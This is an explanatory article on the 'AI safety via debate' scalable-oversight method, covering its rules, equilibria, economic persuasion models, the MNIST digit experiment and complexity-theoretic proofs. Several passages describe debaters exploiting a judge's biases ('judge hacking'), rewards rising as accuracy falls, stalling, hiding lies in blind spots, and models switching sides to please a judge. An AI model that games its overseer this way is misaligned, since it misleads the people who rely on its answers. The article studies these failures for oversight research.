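# AI safety via debate: what it converges to when a human judge decides what is true

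## How a debate works and what the judge decides

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They envisioned a human judge who may know far less about the question than either system. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems at tasks that people cannot check unaided.

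A learning system needs a signal that marks some outputs as better than others. In chess, the rules supply it. Where no rule exists, a person can supply it if they can recognise success. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can tell whether the robot landed one. People can't supply the signal reliably when a bad output looks just like a good one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies millions, so every passage has to be right, but it would be too expensive to have experts read a whole contract closely for each training label.

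People could still train a model on their impressions of its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which does roughly this, people score or rank outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains the model to sound truthful, which it can do without being truthful.

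An answer key would fix this, but it would also make debate unnecessary, since one would train on the key directly, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out. Such keys get scarcer as AI systems take on broader and more complex tasks. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), it is harder to write a reward for these tasks that a computer can verify and that covers everything relevant.

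The idea for a solution comes from board games. A novice who sees a single move by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any human, can't tell whether the move is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two play on to the end of the game, the novice only has to count the score. Irving and colleagues hoped that arguments could work the same way.

### The rules

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

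1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system won. This decision is the verdict.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

Nothing in step 5 mentions the correct answer. That is deliberate, since the game has to work on questions whose answers nobody has.

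Experimenters vary the scoring a little. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used an AI judge and took eight independent votes on each debate. If six votes went to one side, that side received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The rewards sum to one instead of zero, which doesn't change how either side should play.

AI researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from the safety proposal, in which the debaters address their arguments to a judge.

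### One line of argument for a whole tree

Irving and colleagues explain the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Of the two AI systems, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so the judge now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bob wins.

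The debate ends when the losing side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. It doesn't end as soon as the judge feels ready to decide, because the judge may feel sure after the opening answers and sure of the opposite one statement later.

The debate about Bali left out many considerations, such as the beaches, the price of the flight and the jet lag. All the possible debates form a tree, in which each statement branches into every possible reply. The judge reads only one path through this tree, which contains 10,000 complete debates if there are ten plausible statements at each of four turns.

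One branch can be enough because strong debaters anticipate each other's replies. Bob mentions the expedited service because it wins. A strong Alice foresees that reply, so she would have raised a different objection to Bali if it had a better chance of winning. If both sides make the best available statement at every turn and Alaska still loses, no other objection would have saved it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* follows one of the unused branches, in which Alice objects that Bali is far too hot. Bob answers that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob says it's January. Alaska loses this branch too, arguably by a wider margin.

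By this reasoning, a debater should lose for switching to a better answer, which human debaters would find strange. Suppose Alice had answered "Alaska", heard "Bali" from her opponent, and then said that Hawaii was better still. That would be progress in a conversation, but in a debate she should lose immediately, because she claimed Alaska and Bali was enough to beat it. Debates stay short because neither side may move to another branch of the argument.

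It also depends heavily on the debaters' skill. If they misjudge which lines will win, the one debate the judge reads is poor evidence about the other 9,999. Alice plays badly in this example, since a perfect Alice would have opened with the best destination. A judge who can reliably compare any two destinations will prefer the better one, so a perfect opponent can beat any other opening bid.

Each branch of the tree ends in a decision by the judge, so a well-played debate is evidence of how *this judge* would decide the other well-played debates on the question. Whether Bali really is the best choice is a separate matter, and it affects the result only as far as the debaters can get the judge to see it.

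### Self-play and equilibrium

The debaters learn through self-play, the technique behind AlphaZero, in which a system improves by playing against itself. Kenton and colleagues used different prompts to train a single model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with about half of each training batch going to each role. Training this way keeps the opponents evenly matched, which matters because a debater much stronger than its opponent might get away with lies that the opponent cannot refute. The task also gets harder as the system improves, because better criticism is harder to defend against.

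Theorists expect that such training, if it worked perfectly, would end at an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing only its own. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, rely on the standard result that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same expected payoff. The debaters' answers can still differ between equilibria. In a simple model of debate, they found that the best answers to give can fill a whole interval, which need not contain the true answer.

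Irving and colleagues hoped that at every equilibrium both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. That hope depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Without it, an equilibrium only means that both debaters are playing as well as possible in front of a given judge, and real training gets close to an equilibrium at best.

After training, the user may not need the debate. In the original proposal, the user can just take the system's opening answer, since training has already shaped it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate without the human and trust the first system's output as long as the second points out no flaw.

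### Taking the opponent away, and choosing sides

Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, which has no opponent. In a consultancy, one expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues introduced this set-up as a worst case of RLHF, with a single expert whom the judge cannot trust. In their experiment, people played all the roles, and the experts had read a story that the judges had not. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

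Michael and colleagues told each debater which answer to defend. In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers, so both may choose the same one and neither has to lie. Most experiments assign the positions, partly because human debaters may prefer to tell the truth, and an experiment in which nobody lies provides little evidence about whether lies win. Sam Bowman, one of Michael's co-authors, gave another reason in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He said that if a model picks a side, researchers shouldn't assume it has picked the one best supported by the evidence it can bring.

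Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both consultancy and debate with language models in every role. When a lone consultant chose which answer to defend, the judge was equally likely to believe it whether the answer was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts would risk reinforcing the consultant's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

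The side a model chooses to defend also depends on the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which side four language models took on 145 moral and other contested questions. They then described to each model a judge who leaned the other way and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when the prompt described no judge. Nobody had trained these models to win debates, so this tendency had another source, but one would expect a reward for winning to strengthen it.

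### Fact, considered answer, verdict

A perfectly trained pair of debaters might give us any of three answers. The first is the fact, which is the answer that is correct whatever any judge thinks. The second is the considered answer, which the judge would reach after checking every step of a full argument. The third is the verdict, which the judge actually reaches after one debate. On an easy algebra problem all three are the same, which is probably why people confuse them.

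Kovařík and Carey use one function to measure how far an answer is from the truth and another, which depends on the judge, to assign the reward. Only some debates are what they call truth-promoting, meaning that best play by both sides always leads to an answer at zero distance from the truth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues aim at the considered answer and define correctness by human judgment. They write this answer as M^O(x), where x is the question, M is a procedure for working through it in small steps, and O is the human who answers the small question at each step. Nobody carries out the whole procedure; the debate is supposed to reveal its result with far less work. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* sets a higher standard, the answer a person would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium.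 It rules out by assumption mistakes that can remain in M^O(x), since a judge who misreads the same kind of evidence at every step will misread it in the full procedure too.

In this invented example, the fact, the judge's considered answer and the verdict all differ. A nature reserve has 10,000 photographs from automatic cameras, and the question is how many show a wolf. The correct number is 300. Another 40 show a breed of sheepdog that the judge always mistakes for a wolf, so the judge's considered answer, after going through all 10,000, would be 340. But the judge has only ten minutes. One debater says 300. The other says 900 and shows the judge twenty photographs from cameras near a den, almost all with wolves in them. The first debater objects that the den isn't typical, but the judge finds the photographs more convincing, and the verdict is 900.

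Training could settle on any of these numbers. If the judge keeps accepting the argument about the den, debaters will learn to say 900. If they instead learn to split the count into batches and narrow every disagreement down to one photograph, which the judge then looks at, a debater who says 900 will lose. A debater who says 300, the true count, will also lose, because an opponent who says 340 can show the judge a photograph of a sheepdog that the judge will mistake for a wolf. The true count wins only if a debater can also teach the judge to tell the two animals apart.

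The reward follows the judge's verdict, whatever instructions the judge is given. Irving and colleagues suggest wording such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The judge in the example could follow that in good faith and still say 900. Instructions do affect verdicts, and Irving and colleagues expect play near equilibrium to depend critically on them, for instance on how much weight the judge gives to a better argument compared with an exposed flaw. The designers can't reward honesty directly, because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward. If they rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, the two could agree on lies that sound consistent.

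In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answers to the mathematics problems out of the debate training, which let them compare each system's reward with its accuracy. When a single system learned to convince the AI judge with no opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With an opponent, accuracy held up much better, although the opponent also learned to exploit the judge until the experimenters limited the length of its criticisms. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call it judge hacking when a system wins by exploiting the judge's biases.

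After Bowman's talk, an audience member asked whether the equilibrium strategy might be to hide mistakes in people's blind spots. Bowman agreed that this was a real worry. He would rely on a small group of heavily trained judges, and he suspects that a careful judge who keeps being fooled by the same fallacy eventually learns to spot it. But he said "none of this works" if some flaws in human reasoning run too deep for judges to learn to spot them.

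## Why honesty is supposed to win

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They had no proof of this honesty-wins assumption for human judges, and they regarded it as something to test separately in each setting.

Irving and colleagues gave reasons to expect honesty to win. They built a website where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and try to convince a third person, who can't see it, which animal it shows. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed a dog, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice answers that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then needs another lie that fits his earlier ones.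 Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. They played this game only informally, but found it extremely hard to lie against someone who knew how to play.

The scoring also helps the honest debater, who can win by exposing one flaw, however many other points the opponent made. In competitive debating, by contrast, a team loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered. A liar in AI debate therefore has to defend every statement, because the honest debater can attack any of them.

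If the assumption holds, Irving and colleagues hope for three more things. The first is that both debaters are honest at every equilibrium. The second is that self-play or a similar method can get close to an equilibrium and stay there, which could fail if honest debaters forget how to answer lies. The third is that debaters at equilibrium will be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures, which matters because a safe method has to compete with unsafe ones.

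Later work made these hopes more precise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires that both debaters be honest when each plays its best response. It also requires that this hold for debaters with realistic limits on computation, since training can't reach an equilibrium that only an unlimited debater could play. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) explains why the second requirement matters. In earlier protocols that break a problem into parts, a dishonest debater could use little computation to produce an argument that had a refutation, but the honest opponent could only find it by solving an intractable problem.

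The claim that honesty wins also has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may depend on the lie in complicated ways. In the stronger version, a debater who follows the honest strategy wins whatever the opponent does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves the stronger version for its protocol, on each individual question, and argues that training towards it should be more stable. Either proof has to assume something about the judge, because the judge's verdict alone determines the debaters' reward.

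### Two worlds with the same transcripts

Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it. More generally, this is a reason not to assume that the truth will be available.

Two worlds could differ only in how a coin landed. The debaters, Alice and Bob, know which world they are in, but they can make the same statements in both. The judge sees only the transcript, so a given transcript gets the same verdict in both worlds. A table of who wins for each pair of strategies Alice and Bob could use is therefore the same in both worlds. The equilibria depend only on this table, so they are the same too. If "heads" is the winning answer when the coin landed heads, it is also the winning answer when the coin landed tails, even though it is false.

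Kovařík and Carey define a debater's reward as *u*(*t*, *e*(*w*)), where *t* is the dialogue, *w* is the true state of the world and *e*(*w*) is the result of one check that the judge carries out. The formula doesn't include their measure of how far an answer is from the truth. The world can affect the reward only if it changes the result of the check or limits what the debaters can say. The pixels in the cat photograph limit what the debaters can say, because nobody can reveal a green pixel that isn't there. Most of the hope for debate therefore depends on evidence that debaters can't fake, or on a judge who knows enough to treat true and false statements differently.

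*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves a related result for zero-sum debates in which messages carry no penalty. Even if the judge uses the best possible rule for interpreting the debate, in the worst equilibrium under that rule the judge errs exactly as often as with no debate. The judge can avoid doing worse by ignoring the debate, but can't be sure of doing better because there is an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information, which economists call a babbling equilibrium. This worst-case result shows that the zero-sum reward alone doesn't prevent babbling. It doesn't imply that trained debaters would babble.

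Debaters may be better at arguing for what they believe, in which case they aren't indifferent between the two worlds. Carro and colleagues found some evidence for this, as language models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. However, arguments that went against the models' beliefs did better in pairwise comparisons of quality, particularly on clarity and relevance. Training on verdicts would probably shrink any advantage in arguing for one's beliefs, because the advantage exists only where an untrained debater is less skilled at arguing for the other side.

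### A judge who starts too far away

The coin is an extreme case, since the judge learns nothing. The honest side can also lose when it has the better arguments, as an invented example shows.

The example uses log-odds to measure the judge's belief. If the judge gives a claim probability *p*, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Zero means even odds, and a negative number means the judge thinks the claim is probably false. This scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up.

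Suppose a claim is true, the honest debater's best case adds 1.5 to the judge's log-odds for it, and the opponent's best reply subtracts 0.5. The example below compares two judges who differ only in their starting log-odds.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | −2 (12%) | −0.5 (38%) |
| After the honest case | −0.5 (38%) | +1 (73%) |
| After the reply | −1 (27%) | +0.5 (62%) |
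| Verdict | the claim is false | the claim is true |

Both judges hear the same debate, and both start out thinking the claim is probably false. The honest side wins whenever the judge's initial log-odds that the claim is true are above −1, a probability of about 27%. Irving and colleagues expected a similar threshold for judging ability, above which debate would work, but they did not know whether people are above it.

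Suppose the debaters can choose their own answers in front of the first judge. A debater who tells the truth against a liar loses, and if both give the same answer, each has an even chance. The false answer therefore never does worse than the true one and sometimes does better, so both debaters give it. Neither exposes the lie because neither would gain by it, and the judge sees two expert systems agreeing with what the judge already thought.

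Irving and colleagues are optimistic partly because no debater is forced to lie, but with this judge, no debater has to tell the truth either. Assigning one debater to the true side would ensure that the judge hears arguments for it, but it wouldn't change the verdict. To change the verdict, the honest debater would need an argument worth more than 2.5, perhaps one that challenges the reason for the judge's starting belief. Experiments on people with false beliefs test whether debaters can find such arguments.

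### Feature debates

The first judge's problem was inaccurate starting beliefs. In a simple model that Kovařík and Carey call a feature debate, the truth can lose even when the judge's starting beliefs are exactly right.

This model represents the world as an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, such as a pixel's brightness. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function of the features, also between 0 and 1. Each debater states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, with *N* turns each. The model leaves out lies about features, since the opponent could point one out and the judge could check it. The judge starts with the correct probability of every possible world, updates on each revealed feature and ends with an estimate of the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins, and the margin is the difference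 between the two answers' distances from it. The judge's only mistake is to treat the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance, when the debaters picked them to persuade.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate reaches the true answer, because either debater alone can reveal all of them and the other can't prevent it. One more relevant feature is enough to break this guarantee. For some questions, the error in the worst world can then be 1, the maximum, and for others the average error is one half.

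Some true answers take longer to defend. For example, a debate might ask whether ten parts are all sound, when each is equally likely to be sound or faulty and all ten are in fact sound. The honest debater needs ten turns to show this, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. If each side has five turns, the judge hears about five sound parts, gives the other five a 1 in 32 chance of all being sound, and ends up about 97% sure of the wrong answer.

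Other questions leave the judge undecided or repeatedly changing their mind. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and each switch is on with probability one half. The judge stays at 50% until the last switch is known, so unless one debater can reveal every switch alone, the best answer to give is one half, which is always wrong. If switches are usually off but these ones are on, the judge expects the remaining switches to be off after each revelation. The judge is therefore confident of one answer, then equally confident of the opposite one after the next switch is revealed, and so on until time runs out.

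Debaters can also stall. Kovařík and Carey add an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to a question. Together, they leave the judge's initial estimate unchanged. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. With many such pairs, the dishonest debater can use up the whole debate. The stalling is worse if each fix takes several turns to explain.

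The model also suggests a test that needs no answer key, which is to swap the order of speaking. When optimal debaters give different answers, speaking second is an advantage, and the more the order can change the judge's final estimate, the larger the error the designers have to allow for. Carro and colleagues found a significant bias towards the second speaker when their language models took turns, which is a bad sign by this test. Passing the test proves little, though, because in the debate about the ten parts the order makes no difference and the judge is wrong either way.

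Kovařík and Carey found two more favorable cases. In one, the features are independent pieces of evidence that add up, as in the example with two judges. Each side presents its strongest points, the order doesn't matter, and there is a single best answer. That answer's error, in log-odds, comes from the arguments that each side had no time to make. If the honest debater in front of the first judge had four more points worth 0.5 each, a judge with time to hear them would have finished at +1 instead of −1. But the "truth" here is the probability that a judge with correct starting beliefs would reach after seeing every feature. This considered answer can still differ from the fact if the complete evidence is misleading.

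In the other case, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. After *N* turns each, the error is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where *L* limits how much the answer can vary between worlds and the brackets mean rounding down. Debate can therefore get close to the truth long before the debaters have revealed everything. The error is at most a sixteenth of *L* after 16 turns each, and less than a thousandth of *L* after 100.

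These results apply to debates with a judge who starts from the correct probabilities. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts from the wrong probabilities, and they warn that the failures they constructed as worst cases might then become the norm.

### Competition between persuaders in economics

Economists have been studying a similar problem since the 1980s, in which a decision maker needs information that only interested parties have, as when a court hears from two lawyers. Whether competition between the parties helps depends heavily on whether they can lie.

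Suppose first that the parties can't lie but can keep quiet. Even a single party may then have to reveal everything, because a sceptical listener takes silence as a sign of bad news. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons strategically and knows which variables matter and what the parties want. If the decision maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, although it helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

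*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates one of Milgrom and Roberts's results, that all the information is revealed if some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. Two debaters assigned opposite answers to a yes-or-no question meet this condition. It fails when both debaters prefer the answer the judge already believes.

Competition can even reduce what people learn. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Each company can publish a full test of its own drug or publish nothing. Half the patients always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. If both companies publish, each sells to 34% of patients on average, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. But a company that publishes alone sells to only 20%, while its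 rival sells to 40%, so neither publishes. The problem disappears if each company may also test the other's drug, because each would benefit from exposing its rival's failures.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that each party can reveal, on its own, as much as all the parties could reveal together. Honest debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model win for the same reason when they have enough turns. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out useful information with useless messages, but a debater can do this by stalling when the judge has limited time.

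*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) has the most encouraging result for debate. In its model, each party can run any test it likes at no cost. If the game between the parties is zero-sum and their payoffs are not too close to linear in the listener's belief, full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome when no party randomizes.

For example, suppose the verdict is win-or-lose, and the judge, who will pick the likelier side, thinks Alice's answer is 70% likely to be right. Bob will lose if the debate stops there, so he runs another test that might refute Alice, since a bad result can't leave him worse off. If the judge put Alice's answer at 30%, she would do the same. Whoever is behind keeps testing until the judge is certain. The argument assumes that tests can settle any question, that nobody can fake the results, and that the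 judge shares the debaters' starting probabilities and updates correctly. In the example with two judges, the honest debater had no such test to run and faced a judge with a different starting belief.

When time is short, the rules for picking a winner strongly affect how often the listener decides correctly. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied a listener who must decide which of two sides has more of five facts in its favour. The debaters know all five facts, can cite only those that support their own side, and can make two arguments in total. Each fact favours one side or the other, so there are 32 possible combinations. If one debater speaks alone and wins by citing any two facts, the listener gets 10 of the 32 wrong. The best rule for a lone speaker reduces that to 4. When two debaters speak at the same time, the best rule makes 5 expected mistakes, which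 is worse than the best rule for a lone speaker. If the second debater can reply to the first, the best rule makes only 3.

That best rule looks irrational at first, because whether a fact works as a reply depends on which fact it answers, even though all five are independent and carry equal weight. People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to rebut evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok, using evidence of improvement in one of four other cities. Half chose Manila, the nearest of the four.

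*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) proposes a method that relies on the correct side usually having more arguments. In its example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage tends to go with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 historical examples and the other has 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, so the politician announces an arbitrary preference, say for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have four that fit. If the politician ranked all possible sets of four at random and chose whoever offered the higher-ranked set, the economist with 8 examples would win only about 0.2% of the time. The method favors the side with more evidence, so it fails when the correct side has less.

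AI debaters can usually lie, at least about things the judge can't check. When parties with conflicting interests can lie without penalty, the listener learns nothing from them, and when they can't lie at all, the listener learns everything. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models the cases in between, where two opposed and fully informed parties face a penalty for lying that grows with the size of the lie. In the equilibria that hold up under small changes to the model, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the decision maker is sometimes fooled. In an AI debate, the main penalty for lying is the risk that the opponent exposes the lie and the judge notices, so the assumption that honesty wins depends on this risk being high enough.

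Telling the truth can also be costly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who can't lie but must pay to disclose evidence. Each discloses less when there's a second party, because it expects the other's evidence to correct the decision maker's view anyway. The decision maker can end up worse off than with one party, even if the two want opposite things. Limiting the number of turns in a debate might have a similar effect, since a debater who uses a turn to present evidence gives up the chance to make another argument.

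### The digit experiment

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment in 2018 to test whether honesty would win in practice. It didn't require language, which the models of the time handled poorly. The debaters saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, but the judge didn't. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels.

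One debater had to name the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing bright pixels, four or six in total, and the judge decided which digit fitted better. They could choose pixels to mislead but couldn't fake them. Both debaters were search programs rather than trained models, and they picked each pixel after testing 10,000 continuations of the debate on the judge itself. The liar could try all nine false digits on each image, and the honest debater got credit for the image only if it beat every one.

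In a harder version, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to an answer stops it from changing that answer to suit whichever pixels are revealed. Commitment accounted for about two thirds of the improvement over random pixels in four-pixel games and about half in six-pixel games. Without commitment, the honest side won 81.5% of six-pixel games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Commitment narrowed that gap to three percentage points.

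With six pixels and a liar who had to commit to an answer, some lie still beat the truth on 11.1% of the images, and debaters free to choose their answers would have had an incentive to tell it. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered over many digits, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. Lies that called a 5 an 8, or a 4 a 9, were particularly easy to pass off. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only bright pixels. The obvious way to show that a 5 isn't an 8 is to point at the dark gap where the 8 would have a stroke, but the rule didn't allow that. Most of the bright pixels in a 5 could also belong to an 8, so the honest debater could reveal little that would rule out an 8.

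## Proofs that treat the judge as an oracle

The digit experiment tested one judge on one small task. Irving and colleagues also asked what debate could achieve in principle if the debaters had unlimited computing power and the judge followed a fixed procedure. They answered this using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve.

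### Complexity classes as lengths of debate

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists consider such algorithms fast. If the number of steps instead doubles with every extra digit, a question a few hundred digits long takes too many steps to answer in practice.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. In NP, a "yes" comes with evidence that a fast algorithm can check, though finding the evidence may be very hard. For example, checking a timetable for clashes is much easier than drawing up one without any. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Most theorists believe that each class is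 larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved this.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, which reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. If *H* has to answer alone, it can handle the problems in P. If one system may first offer a statement *x*, the answer is yes when some *x* convinces *H*, which gives NP. Now let an opponent reply with *y*. Alice, who argues for yes, wins if she has a statement that survives every possible reply:

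∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

The symbol ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another symbol, so a longer debate has the form

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas express exactly the problems in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues conclude that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a formula, and the formula already describes a two-player game.

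### Counting primes

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. The judge doesn't want to test 100 numbers, so Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two counts add up to 26. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number is left.

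| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 + 11 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 + 5 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 + 3 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 0 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 | |

Whichever range Alice puts the extra prime in, Bob can challenge that range. Eventually she has to claim that 91 is prime, and she loses because the judge sees that 91 is 7 × 13. The judge has done six additions and tested one number. If Alice had said 25 and split every range correctly, Bob would have had no error to challenge.

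The amount of work the judge avoids grows quickly with the range. There are far more primes below 2^400 than atoms in the observable universe, but the judge needs only about 400 additions and one test.

Suppose the judge's only mistake is to think 91 is prime, which is easy to do because 91 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Alice then wins the debate in the table. If she says 25 instead, Bob follows the halves down to 91, she says it isn't prime, and the judge disagrees with her. With this judge, 26 beats every other answer, including the correct one, 25.

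The theorem still holds because it applies to any polynomial-time *H*, including one that outputs "prime" for 91. If this judge tested all 100 numbers, they would also count 26 primes, so optimal play has produced the judge's considered answer. The designers could add a rule that lets Alice show the factors 7 and 13, but that amounts to choosing a better *H*, and the theorem provides no way to choose one.

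### Instructions, judgments and a transcript

The PSPACE theorem doesn't limit how much computation the debaters can use. Alice has to know the true number of primes below 2^400 to defend it, and the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^200 steps to find it. They call their complexity results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed what they call doubly-efficient debate in 2023. The honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge does far less. In their notation for the considered answer, *M*^*O*(*x*), the procedure *M* is a set of written instructions. Theorists call *O*, the person who answers its yes-or-no questions, an oracle because the proofs use the answers without assuming anything about how *O* arrives at them. (*O* can also stand for other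 outside information, such as a search result or a camera reading.)

In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions *M* are to search the literature, discard any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis. Most of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgment, so that question goes to *O*. The final answer is *M*^*O*(*x*), where *x* is the existing literature.

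The protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes out a transcript of the whole procedure, including the answer she predicts *O* would give to each question.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier lines it depends on. If the step is mechanical, the judge checks it against the instructions. If it's a question for *O*, a person answers it. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it's wrong.

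If Alice defends the answer that *M* gives, she can write the true transcript, and no challenge will succeed. The honest side can therefore defend any right claim, a property called completeness. If she defends a different answer, her transcript must contain a wrong step, because a transcript without one would end in *M*^*O*(*x*). Bob finds the step by running *M* himself and comparing the transcripts. The honest side can therefore defeat any wrong claim, which is called soundness.

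If *M* takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The person answers at most one question, however large *T* is. In this model, the honesty-wins assumption becomes a theorem because a lie is defined as a departure from *M*^*O*(*x*) and both debaters know how *O* would answer.

In the proof, Alice and Bob can consult the oracle *O* as often as they like. In training, real debaters would have to predict a person's answers from what they have learned about people, and only the judge's question would take human time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that AI systems may not be able to predict these answers so accurately, and they leave open whether roughly accurate predictions would be enough.

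*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a plain-language account of this work, uses the example of Robert Moses to show how a second debater reduces the judge's work. Moses never held elected office, but he drafted New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and legislators passed them without noticing. Expert lawyers would have had to read every line to find those phrases, whereas an equally skilled opponent could have pointed them out.

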